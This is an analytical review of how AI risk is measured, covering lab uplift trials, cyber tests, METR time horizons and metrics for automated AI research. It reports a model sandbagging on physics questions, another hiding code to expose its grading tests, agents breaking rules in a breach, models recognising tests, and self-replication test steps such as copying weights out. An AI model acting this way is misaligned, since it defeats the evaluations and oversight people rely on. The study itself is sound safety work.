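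The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory. Nobody taught them the methods, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Their five tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used a virus that doesn't cause disease. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

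Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate the internet group achieved, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Both are well below the 95% that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

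Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that interval, and the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

In the AI group, 68.8% kept cells alive, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

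For novices using mid-2025 models, the trial is fairly good evidence against a fivefold uplift on a typical task, and poor evidence against a twofold one. Even a modest uplift could add up over a long project. If a project needed five independent tasks and AI made each of them 1.42 times as likely to succeed, it would make the whole project almost six times as likely to succeed:

1.42^5 ≈ 5.8

The trial showed no sign of this. The AI group completed the core sequence slightly less often than the other group, but nine completions in total are too few to settle the question.

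The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Respondents predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were too high, as was the difference between them. Reviewers therefore cannot rely on expert panels alone to judge what a benchmark score means for real laboratory work.

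### Why the novices failed

One explanation for the gap between performance on paper and in the laboratory is tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and cannot easily learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation because a video can show how to handle a sample. But specialists had considered keeping cells alive a clear example of a task that requires tacit knowledge, and the novices did much better at it than expected, even without AI.

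Bad advice was also part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation, reanalysed the DNA assembly task. Participants first had to choose the right fragments, which required no laboratory skill, so AI should have been able to help.

In the AI group, 60 people requested materials for this task, and the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. Many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, 33 used the right fragments in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on work could be as high as 12 in 29 (41%) instead of 12 in 56 (21%).

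If all 60 had chosen the right fragments and then succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That is probably an overestimate, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. The figures cover only the AI group, so they cannot show how much uplift better advice would have produced, but they show that hands-on skill was not the only obstacle.

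The distinction matters because a developer can correct a model's bad advice, but can do less about a user's lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. Liu and colleagues found that agents beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments. A repeat of the trial with current models would therefore probably show more uplift, though neither study measured how much.

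Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio. Their argument is a reasonable warning against being reassured by the trial, but it doesn't establish how often a novice with AI would succeed.

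The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that could make its results overstate or understate the risk. Participants had a ready-made laboratory and did not need to obtain materials, which would be difficult for an attacker. But they could work for only four hours a day over eight weeks, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. They were also novices, so the trial did not test teams of experts or people with basic university training in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with such training may gain more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

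### Trials with newer models

By November 2026 nobody appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a report from that month by Beam's developer, ranks the model among the best on the Virology Capabilities Test, but the developer used only the 107 questions without images from a version with 279. The report also describes a test of knowledge about human pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. Both tests measure what Beam knows, so neither shows how much it would help a novice in a laboratory.

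Time is a bigger obstacle to new trials than money. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, whose account comes from one of the people who ran it. That is between the estimated costs of two leading biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Setting up the trial took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running. By the time such a trial is published, many people have stopped using the models it tested.

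METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper benchmarks that developers apply to every model. A developer could then release a model based on its benchmark scores and tighten its safeguards if a later trial found a problem. This works only when the developer can reverse its decision, which it cannot do after publishing a model's weights. METR also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary, because recent filters against biological misuse probably took months to build.

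### Cyber tests and the events that followed

A cyber test can come closer to the real act than a biology test, because real hacking also takes place on computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Counting the steps an agent completes gives an earlier warning than counting complete attacks. To see why, suppose an agent has the same chance of success at every step and stops at its first failure.

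| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

As reliability improves, the number of steps completed rises steadily, but complete attacks go from rare to common after a fairly small improvement. A reviewer who tracked only complete attacks would have little warning. Real steps vary in difficulty, so progress can also stall at one hard step for a long time and then advance quickly once a new model can do it.

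AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete and how quickly that length doubles. If it doubled every four months, for example, it would grow eightfold in a year. If a government takes a year to act on a result, it will be preparing for much weaker models than the ones attackers are using.

The score also depends on how much the tester spends. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which hacking agents' performance rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in the text they could process. If that amount were four steps, an agent that stops at step 12 in a test would reach step 20 for an attacker who spends a hundred times as much. Comparisons of models over time should therefore use a constant budget, and estimates of the danger should also consider what a wealthy attacker could afford.

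AISI has also commissioned a trial with people. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes how 157 participants attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI. The trial compared people at different skill levels, which is useful because AI might turn beginners into competent attackers or mainly make competent attackers faster, and defenders would prepare differently for each.

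In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign that used its Claude model. RAND's trial still had about two months to run, so it gave no advance warning of the campaign. Earlier results might still have been of limited use, because the trial concerned lower-skilled attackers and Anthropic linked the campaign to the Chinese state.

The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face came with more warning. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had reported that an agent in a competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and the espionage campaign had become public three months before that. Five months is enough time for a developer to improve the isolation and monitoring of its test environments, but probably not for a government to secure a power grid.

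These results gave warning of the skill, but a high score for finding vulnerabilities doesn't indicate that hundreds of agents will cooperate to attack a company outside the test. The attack also depended on the agents' willingness to break rules, their ability to communicate and OpenAI's weak monitoring, none of which the competition measured. The surprise came from these factors, which follow capability in the causal chain.

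Scores from the test that led to the breach would have been even less informative. Many of the agents were working on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so a reviewer given only a table of passes and failures would have seen agents failing at difficult tasks and missed the evidence of danger in the logs.

Evaluators could get closer to predicting such events by testing what agents do when a task is impossible or a barrier is weak, but they would also have to read the logs with a particular question in mind. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a few confirmed cases may be enough when the aim is to find rare, serious acts. It then makes sense to search broadly and rule out false alarms by hand. Nobody can yet estimate how often a serious incident follows a rise in cyber scores, because there are only two major events to compare.

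### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

To forecast a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression, a formula that analysts would fit to past trials:

U = b1·BM1 + b2·BM2 + ... + bn·BMn

U is the uplift ratio, BM1 to BMn are a model's scores on different benchmarks, and each coefficient b is the change in U associated with a one-point rise in the corresponding score. The best predictors may differ by type of harm. They might include graduate-level biology exams for biological harm, and tests of programming and writing exploits for cyber harm.

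The formula needs a constant because a model that scores zero on everything should have an uplift of about 1. As written, the formula would give it an uplift of zero, which would mean that people with AI achieved nothing.

It also has a ceiling. Suppose an analyst adds a constant of 1 and fits the formula to the laboratory trial's estimate of 1.42, using one benchmark on which the models scored 60%:

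U = 1 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 1.42

A model with a perfect score would then have a predicted uplift of 1.7, so the formula could never predict a twofold uplift, however helpful models became. In practice, analysts would use more data, but any linear formula based on scores that stop at 100% has such a limit.

Vaccaro and colleagues have not fitted the regression or set a standard of accuracy for it. They set standards only for proxy tasks, and those standards are inconsistent. The R² of 0.25 in the main text corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, but the appendix recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06. A sensible standard for the regression would be to predict the uplift of models released after those used to fit it, and to do so better than simply repeating the last trial's result.

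There isn't enough data to try this yet. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine earlier evaluations of AI on harmful tasks. Only one has public data, and four do not report how many people took part. The evaluations together provide nine uplift ratios, from 0.94 to 2.5, all for biological tasks and none for hacking. Most of the ratios come from people answering questions or writing plans.

The measurements are also noisy. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an uplift of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, and the company's next report gave 1.5 for the same model on what appears to be the same task. Anyone fitting a regression to such numbers could easily mistake differences between studies for differences between models.

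Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, and if two scores have always risen at the same rate, running more trials would not show which of them matters for uplift. The forecast may still be accurate while the scores rise together, but it will fail if a developer trains a model to do well on one benchmark without making the model more helpful. The share-price indicator failed in a similar way when share and property prices stopped moving together.

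The regression is worth developing as a way to decide which models need a trial first. Nobody should use it to cancel a trial.

### Saturation and models that recognise a test

A benchmark saturates when the best models get nearly full marks. Its scores then level off even if the danger is still rising, which can mislead someone looking at a chart. A reviewer can avoid this mistake by replacing the benchmark with a harder one, with a period in which testers run both on the same models so that the two series can be joined.

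Benchmarks can stop being useful for a particular decision long before they saturate. With scores at 55–61%, the Virology Capabilities Test still leaves room to distinguish between models, but a developer can no longer use it to show that a model is less capable than an expert. A reviewer should therefore note two dates for each benchmark: when models passed the level that people had relied on as a sign of safety, and when the test stopped distinguishing between strong models.

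A harder problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, observed that one of Anthropic's Claude models often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched Anthropic's intentions.

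A model that recognises that it is being tested might deliberately do badly to hide a capability, which researchers call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite a log in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions, so it should answer some incorrectly. In a test of behaviour, a model might instead follow rules it would break elsewhere.

Either response can make an indicator improve for the wrong reason. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 10% of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of tests, the measured rate is

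0.40 × 10% = 4%

If its successor behaves the same way in real use but recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate is

0.10 × 10% = 1%

A reviewer would see rule-breaking fall by three-quarters, although nothing had changed for users.

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Testers can look for this by making tests more realistic and checking whether the results change, or by comparing test results with logs from real use. Reviewers can also publish the score together with the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested. That share is a lower bound on how often the model recognised the test, because it may do so without mentioning it.

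## Trends in autonomy and in automated AI research

A dangerous-capability evaluation usually tests one harmful skill, but autonomy, the ability to finish work without human help, matters on almost every path to catastrophe. An attacker with autonomous agents needs fewer skilled accomplices, and agents that escape human control can act without any. Researchers therefore measure the length of tasks that AI systems can finish alone and how much of AI research they already do.

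Automated research matters because faster AI progress shortens the lead time of other indicators. If hacking scores would normally rise a year before attackers could cause a catastrophe, and AI progress doubles in speed, governments may have only six months to respond.

### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its hundred or more software tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

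P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b × log2 t)))

Here t is the time a human needs, a reflects how able the agent is, and b is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%:

50% horizon = 2^(a/b)

80% horizon = 2^((a − ln 4)/b)

If the 50% horizon is two hours and b is 0.7, the 80% horizon is about 30 minutes and the 99% horizon is just over one minute. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

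The success rate that matters depends on the danger. An attacker who can try a hundred times can do a lot of harm with an agent that usually fails, but an agent left in charge of a power station needs to succeed far more than 80% of the time.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for the tasks, and agents are typically several times faster on those they complete. An agent with that horizon cannot necessarily do whatever a person does in two hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained, a computer can mark them, and the human times come from people new to the project. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

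METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends, but the length of the horizons differed greatly between domains. A model's horizon on software tasks therefore shouldn't be taken as its horizon for planning a biological attack.

### Competing doubling times

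*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, version 1.1, and re-estimated 14 models. The table combines those estimates with later ones from METR's tracker.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
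|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours |

GPT-5's estimated time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the old tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the new ones, an increase of more than 50% for the same model. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but errors of this size are too small to explain the growth since 2023.

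The horizon's estimated growth rate depends on the start date the analyst chooses. The last row below comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that relies partly on another outlet's account.

| Data | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
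| 2019 to January 2026, version 1.1 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 to January 2026, version 1.1 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 to January 2026, version 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Up to November 2026, extended tasks | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The choice of window greatly affects forecasts. Starting from 16 hours, two years of doubling every seven months would bring the horizon to about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work. Doubling every 89 days would bring it to about 4,700 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. The shorter window is more relevant if the trend really changed in 2024, but it contains fewer models, so each one influences the result more. Because each window has this kind of trade-off, a reviewer should publish the results from both.

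### The ceiling and the cheating problem

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with version 1.1. The new set has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. Once an agent succeeds at most of them, the fitted curve crosses 50% success beyond the longest tasks, where METR has no data. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated.

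Cheating made the measure even less certain. In June, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

The model's horizon was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated these attempts. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a difference of about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

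Cheating makes test results hard to interpret under any scoring rule. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives credit for breaking into the marking system instead of for the work. For someone worried about loss of control, the cheating rate may matter more than measured ability, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were trying to get a passing score. METR adds that an agent's instructions can change how often it cheats, so the cheating rate also needs to be measured under fixed test conditions.

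In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Using longer tasks, METR could again estimate a time horizon for the best models. According to Faisal, these models can now finish tasks that take an expert about a working week, but none met METR's standard on work that requires judgement rather than a checkable answer.

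The time horizon is a better guide to how well AI systems do work with a checkable answer, and some harmful work is of this kind, such as writing code that breaks into a server. It is a poorer guide to how well they could plan a campaign against defenders who react, which takes more judgement.

### Tests of self-replication

An agent could become hard to shut down if it copied itself to computers that its developer doesn't control. The UK's AISI tests steps in this process separately with a set of tasks called RepliBench. The tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a secured system, starting the copy on new machines, and keeping it running. In 2025, AISI found that the best models could complete many of these steps but struggled with others, such as passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

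These tests are more relevant to loss of control than a general time horizon is. The July breach gave no clear evidence that agents could survive a shutdown. Testing whether a copy of an agent can persist measures that ability directly.

The average score can mislead, though. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time at three of the parts and never at the fourth. Its average is 68%, but it cannot replicate. If it later succeeds 50% of the time at the fourth part, the average rises only to 80%, while the chance of completing all four in one attempt rises from zero to 36%:

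0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.36

Reviewers should therefore report the score on the weakest part as well as the average. They should also account for human help, because an accomplice with a bank account could complete the one step an agent can't. Even a perfect score would show only that an agent could replicate itself under test conditions, not that it would try or that a developer's security would fail.

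### Metrics for automated AI research

AI research and development (R&D) includes choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics for how much of this work AI has taken over and what effects this has. Several metrics serve more than one purpose, so the grouping below is by main use.

| Question | Metrics |
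|---|---|
| How much of the work is automated? | Scores on AI research tasks; trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams; how researchers spend their time; number of researchers and how their performance varies; division of computing power between activities; computing as a share of R&D spending |
| How fast is AI progressing? | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a fixed level of performance; staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, by team |
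| Is human oversight keeping up? | AI's part in high-stakes decisions; actions AI may take without approval; share of planted sabotage that staff or monitors catch; tests for misaligned behaviour; defects in AI-made work; real attempts by AI to subvert research |

The most important measure of oversight is the gap between how much the work needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow this gap if it frees researchers to check more work or if AI makes fewer mistakes than people. It can also widen it if it produces more output to check or if people lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors.

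Chan and colleagues want reviewers to combine metrics because a single metric, such as computing's share of R&D spending, can rise for different reasons. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on researchers and $4 billion on computing. If it doubles its computing budget, computing rises from 80% to 89% of its R&D spending. The extra money might pay for thousands of AI agents doing research, or for one larger training run designed entirely by people. A better measure would separate the computing used by internal agents from the computing used for training and for serving customers.

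The share of code that AI writes has other weaknesses as an indicator. It cannot rise above 100%, so it is of little use for measuring further automation once AI writes nearly all the code. It also gives more weight to a thousand lines of routine code than to ten lines that contain a new idea.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic says that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its research work, up from 1% in March. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), AI leads when it does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. On the same scale, AI at least "collaborates" on over 90% of the work. The automated share of research could therefore be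 26% or over 90%, depending on which level a reader counts as automation.

OpenAI measures how often its agents complete real research tasks, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

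The results varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs but only 25% when writing code for the systems that run models. OpenAI warns that staff may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved. The figures understate progress if staff moved on to harder tasks, and overstate it if staff learned which tasks suit agents.

OpenAI's data also give some idea of how much autonomy people grant agents, which capability tests cannot measure. Daily agent work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% at least 16. Someone running 16 agents cannot watch each of them closely. Bodkin and colleagues report that the creator of Anthropic's programming agent places the company at a stage where people step in only for exceptions.

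These users are among the world's most enthusiastic, so the figures don't represent a typical workplace. But these users are also building the next models, and a mistake they miss could affect everyone who uses those models.

### Is AI research speeding up?

A company's agents can do more work without making AI progress faster. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data to find out whether progress there had accelerated, and published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

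METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on training compute as an indicator, because the best available evidence of acceleration would not have shown up in it. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI doing research.

Outsiders cannot check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

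Staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the doubling in progress. They may be overestimating, but the two figures are compatible if AI speeds up only part of the research. If half the work becomes 12 times as fast and the rest does not change, the overall speed-up is

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

If AI makes 90% of the work 12 times faster, the work as a whole becomes 5.7 times faster. Speeding up the remaining 10% by the same factor would raise the overall speedup to 12, more than doubling it. This is why Chan and colleagues warn that automating a final bottleneck could greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the metrics.

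OpenAI's figures show much less acceleration. Its own index of this kind has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than the industry trend of 14 points a year since late 2024. This comparison may understate the acceleration, because the industry trend covers part of the same period and may already include some of it.

Another objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do at work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tasks with clear right answers favour AI, and that agents at OpenAI and Google can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

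We can check this roughly by fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's success rates for the two groups of tasks. Taking their typical lengths as 2.8 and 5.7 hours gives these estimates:

| | March 2026 | November 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Even the higher figure in METR's update is a small fraction of the working week, which supports Naam's position on the level. But the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents became much more likely to finish hard tasks without becoming much more reliable on easy ones. The 80% figures are uncertain because they are far shorter than the tasks in the data, and changes in the work staff assigned could have produced part of the pattern. Still, the dispute over whether progress is fast or slow may partly be about which success rate to watch.

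I think METR's evidence is strong enough to conclude that progress at Anthropic has probably accelerated, but not that the whole industry has doubled its pace. This is hard to judge partly because outsiders see new models late. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much clearer when the chart includes unreleased models. An indicator that uses only public models can miss the acceleration until the newer models are released.

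If acceleration continues, it could become self-reinforcing. Better AI adds research labour, but discoveries also get harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the balance between these two effects with a number, r. After full automation, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Estimates of r from three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If such values held and nothing else interfered, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

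Those are large assumptions, because the data are limited and a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow research. Companies could help narrow the range for r by reporting how they divide spending between researchers, experiments and running AI agents.

### Late signals and missing triggers

Several of the oversight metrics are lagging indicators. A reviewer can count a defect only after someone has found it, and defects in a trained model may take months to appear. Recent work therefore looks better than it is, just as recent incident counts are too low until all the reports arrive. Average time to discovery is also too low, because it leaves out defects that no one has found yet.

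Bodkin and colleagues also criticize the proposed metrics for not specifying values at which anyone must act. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures for productivity, agent use and how often people intervene, but neither has said what level would make it limit automation. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions once AI has substantially automated over 50% of AI research. By Anthropic's definitions, that point is well in the future if AI must lead the research, but already past if collaboration is enough.

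Anthropic has a threshold for the pace of progress, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The threshold has been difficult to apply. In August Anthropic published a document saying that the speed-up was not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026) reports that a private version of the document said the factor plausibly exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In November Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought it already had.

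When the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, nobody can be confident whether the true value is above or below 2. A company could avoid some of this uncertainty about when to respond by stating in advance how likely it must be that the threshold has been crossed before it acts. For example, it could commit to responding once the midpoint of the interval is above the threshold.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a different kind of trigger. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of research to see whether they understand it without AI help. If they don't, the company would have to stop any release that depends on that work. If staff fail to understand a quarter of such projects, auditing 17 at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. No leading developer has tried this, and passing an audit would not prove that the work is safe. But an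 audit could detect lost understanding before it causes a defect.

### When more autonomy means more risk

Mistakes have more time to spread when an agent works unsupervised for longer. Checking every ten minutes limits the damage an agent can do between checks, but an agent left to work overnight can repeat an error in hundreds of experiments or, as happened in July, attack another company. If the agent's work is used to train the next model, the error may be hard to remove.

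Autonomy and risk can move in opposite directions. People may let agents run for longer because the agents have become more reliable. Revenue can rise because more offices use AI to summarise meetings, and training compute can rise without any new dangerous skill. Faster research may also produce better safeguards. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low.

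The table shows an invented company whose agents do ten times as much work and become four times as reliable.

| | Before | After, with the same quality of review | After, with weaker review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks a day | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tasks with a serious error | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Errors caught in time | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Errors missed a day | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Errors missed per 1,000 tasks | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

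The risk per task falls in both cases, but the total rises. Reviewers would have to catch 96% of errors to keep the total at two missed errors a day. We cannot determine which column a company is in from the number of tasks, the time horizon, or the share of code that AI writes.

I think the case for treating autonomy as a risk indicator is strongest when work grows faster than people's ability to check it. Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this in public AI software projects, where programmers review one another's changes. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate where there were signs of AI use, and to 46% where there were none.

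Reviewers may have had less to say because automatic checks had already removed simple errors, and a person can read code carefully without commenting. But assuming the typical contributor is representative, the number of comments roughly kept pace with the number of reviewers rather than the amount of code, as one would expect if human attention were the limit.

OpenAI's figures suggest how quickly the ratio of agent work to human review can change. If each researcher spent two hours a day checking agents' work, an hour of checking would have covered two hours of agent work at the start of the period and about 23 at the end. The two hours a day are an assumption, because OpenAI's published figures do not include review time. A reviewer should ask for review time before asking for another measure of productivity.

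These ratios are closer to risk than the totals behind them:

| Ratio | What a rise would suggest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of agent work per hour of human review | People check less of each piece of work | A quick glance counts the same as a careful check |
| Share of high-stakes actions without human approval | A mistake can do serious damage before anyone sees it | Approval may be a formality |
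| Serious defects found after release, divided by all serious defects found | Review misses more errors | The most recent defects are still unknown |
| Time to discover an error, divided by the usual length of an unsupervised run | Errors spread through more work before anyone finds them | Slow discoveries enter the figures late |
| Attempts to subvert research per million agent tasks | Agents need closer oversight | Better detection also raises the count |

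A company can reduce the delay in the defect figures by planting known errors in agents' work and recording how many its staff catch each week. The result is available immediately, although planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. The same approach can measure how well automatic monitoring works.

Companies may also be more willing to publish ratios than totals. A rival could learn a lot from how many agents OpenAI runs and what they work on, but much less from the share of the agents' important actions that a person approved.

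## Measures of the state of safeguards

Planting errors in agents' work tests only one safeguard. Reviewers need similar evidence about the others, because a model's capabilities alone do not determine how much harm it does. Suppose people try to misuse a model 1,000 times a year, its safeguards let 10% of those attempts through, and 1% of the attempts that get through cause serious harm. The expected number of serious harms is

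1,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 1

If the next model makes an attempt that gets through three times as likely to succeed, but its safeguards let only 2% through, the expected number falls:

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.6

Someone who tracked only capability would conclude that the danger had tripled.

A reviewer can measure which safeguards an organisation has promised, which it has installed, or which work when tested. The table gives examples for three safeguards.

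| Safeguard | Promised | Installed | Holds under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking misuse | A policy commits the company to filters on its strongest models | Share of products and access routes with filters switched on | Hours an expert needs to defeat the filters |
| Monitoring agents | A policy commits the company to watch its agents | Share of agent activity that monitors cover | Share of planted violations that monitors catch |
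| Containment | A policy commits the company to isolate agents during tests | Share of test environments with working isolation | Share of exercises in which the agent stays inside, and time to shut it down |

Safeguard test results are the measure most directly related to risk, but they are the hardest to get. Anyone can read a company's published policy, but usually only the company knows which safeguards it is using.

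### What companies promise

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer describes how it will identify, assess and control catastrophic risks from its models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

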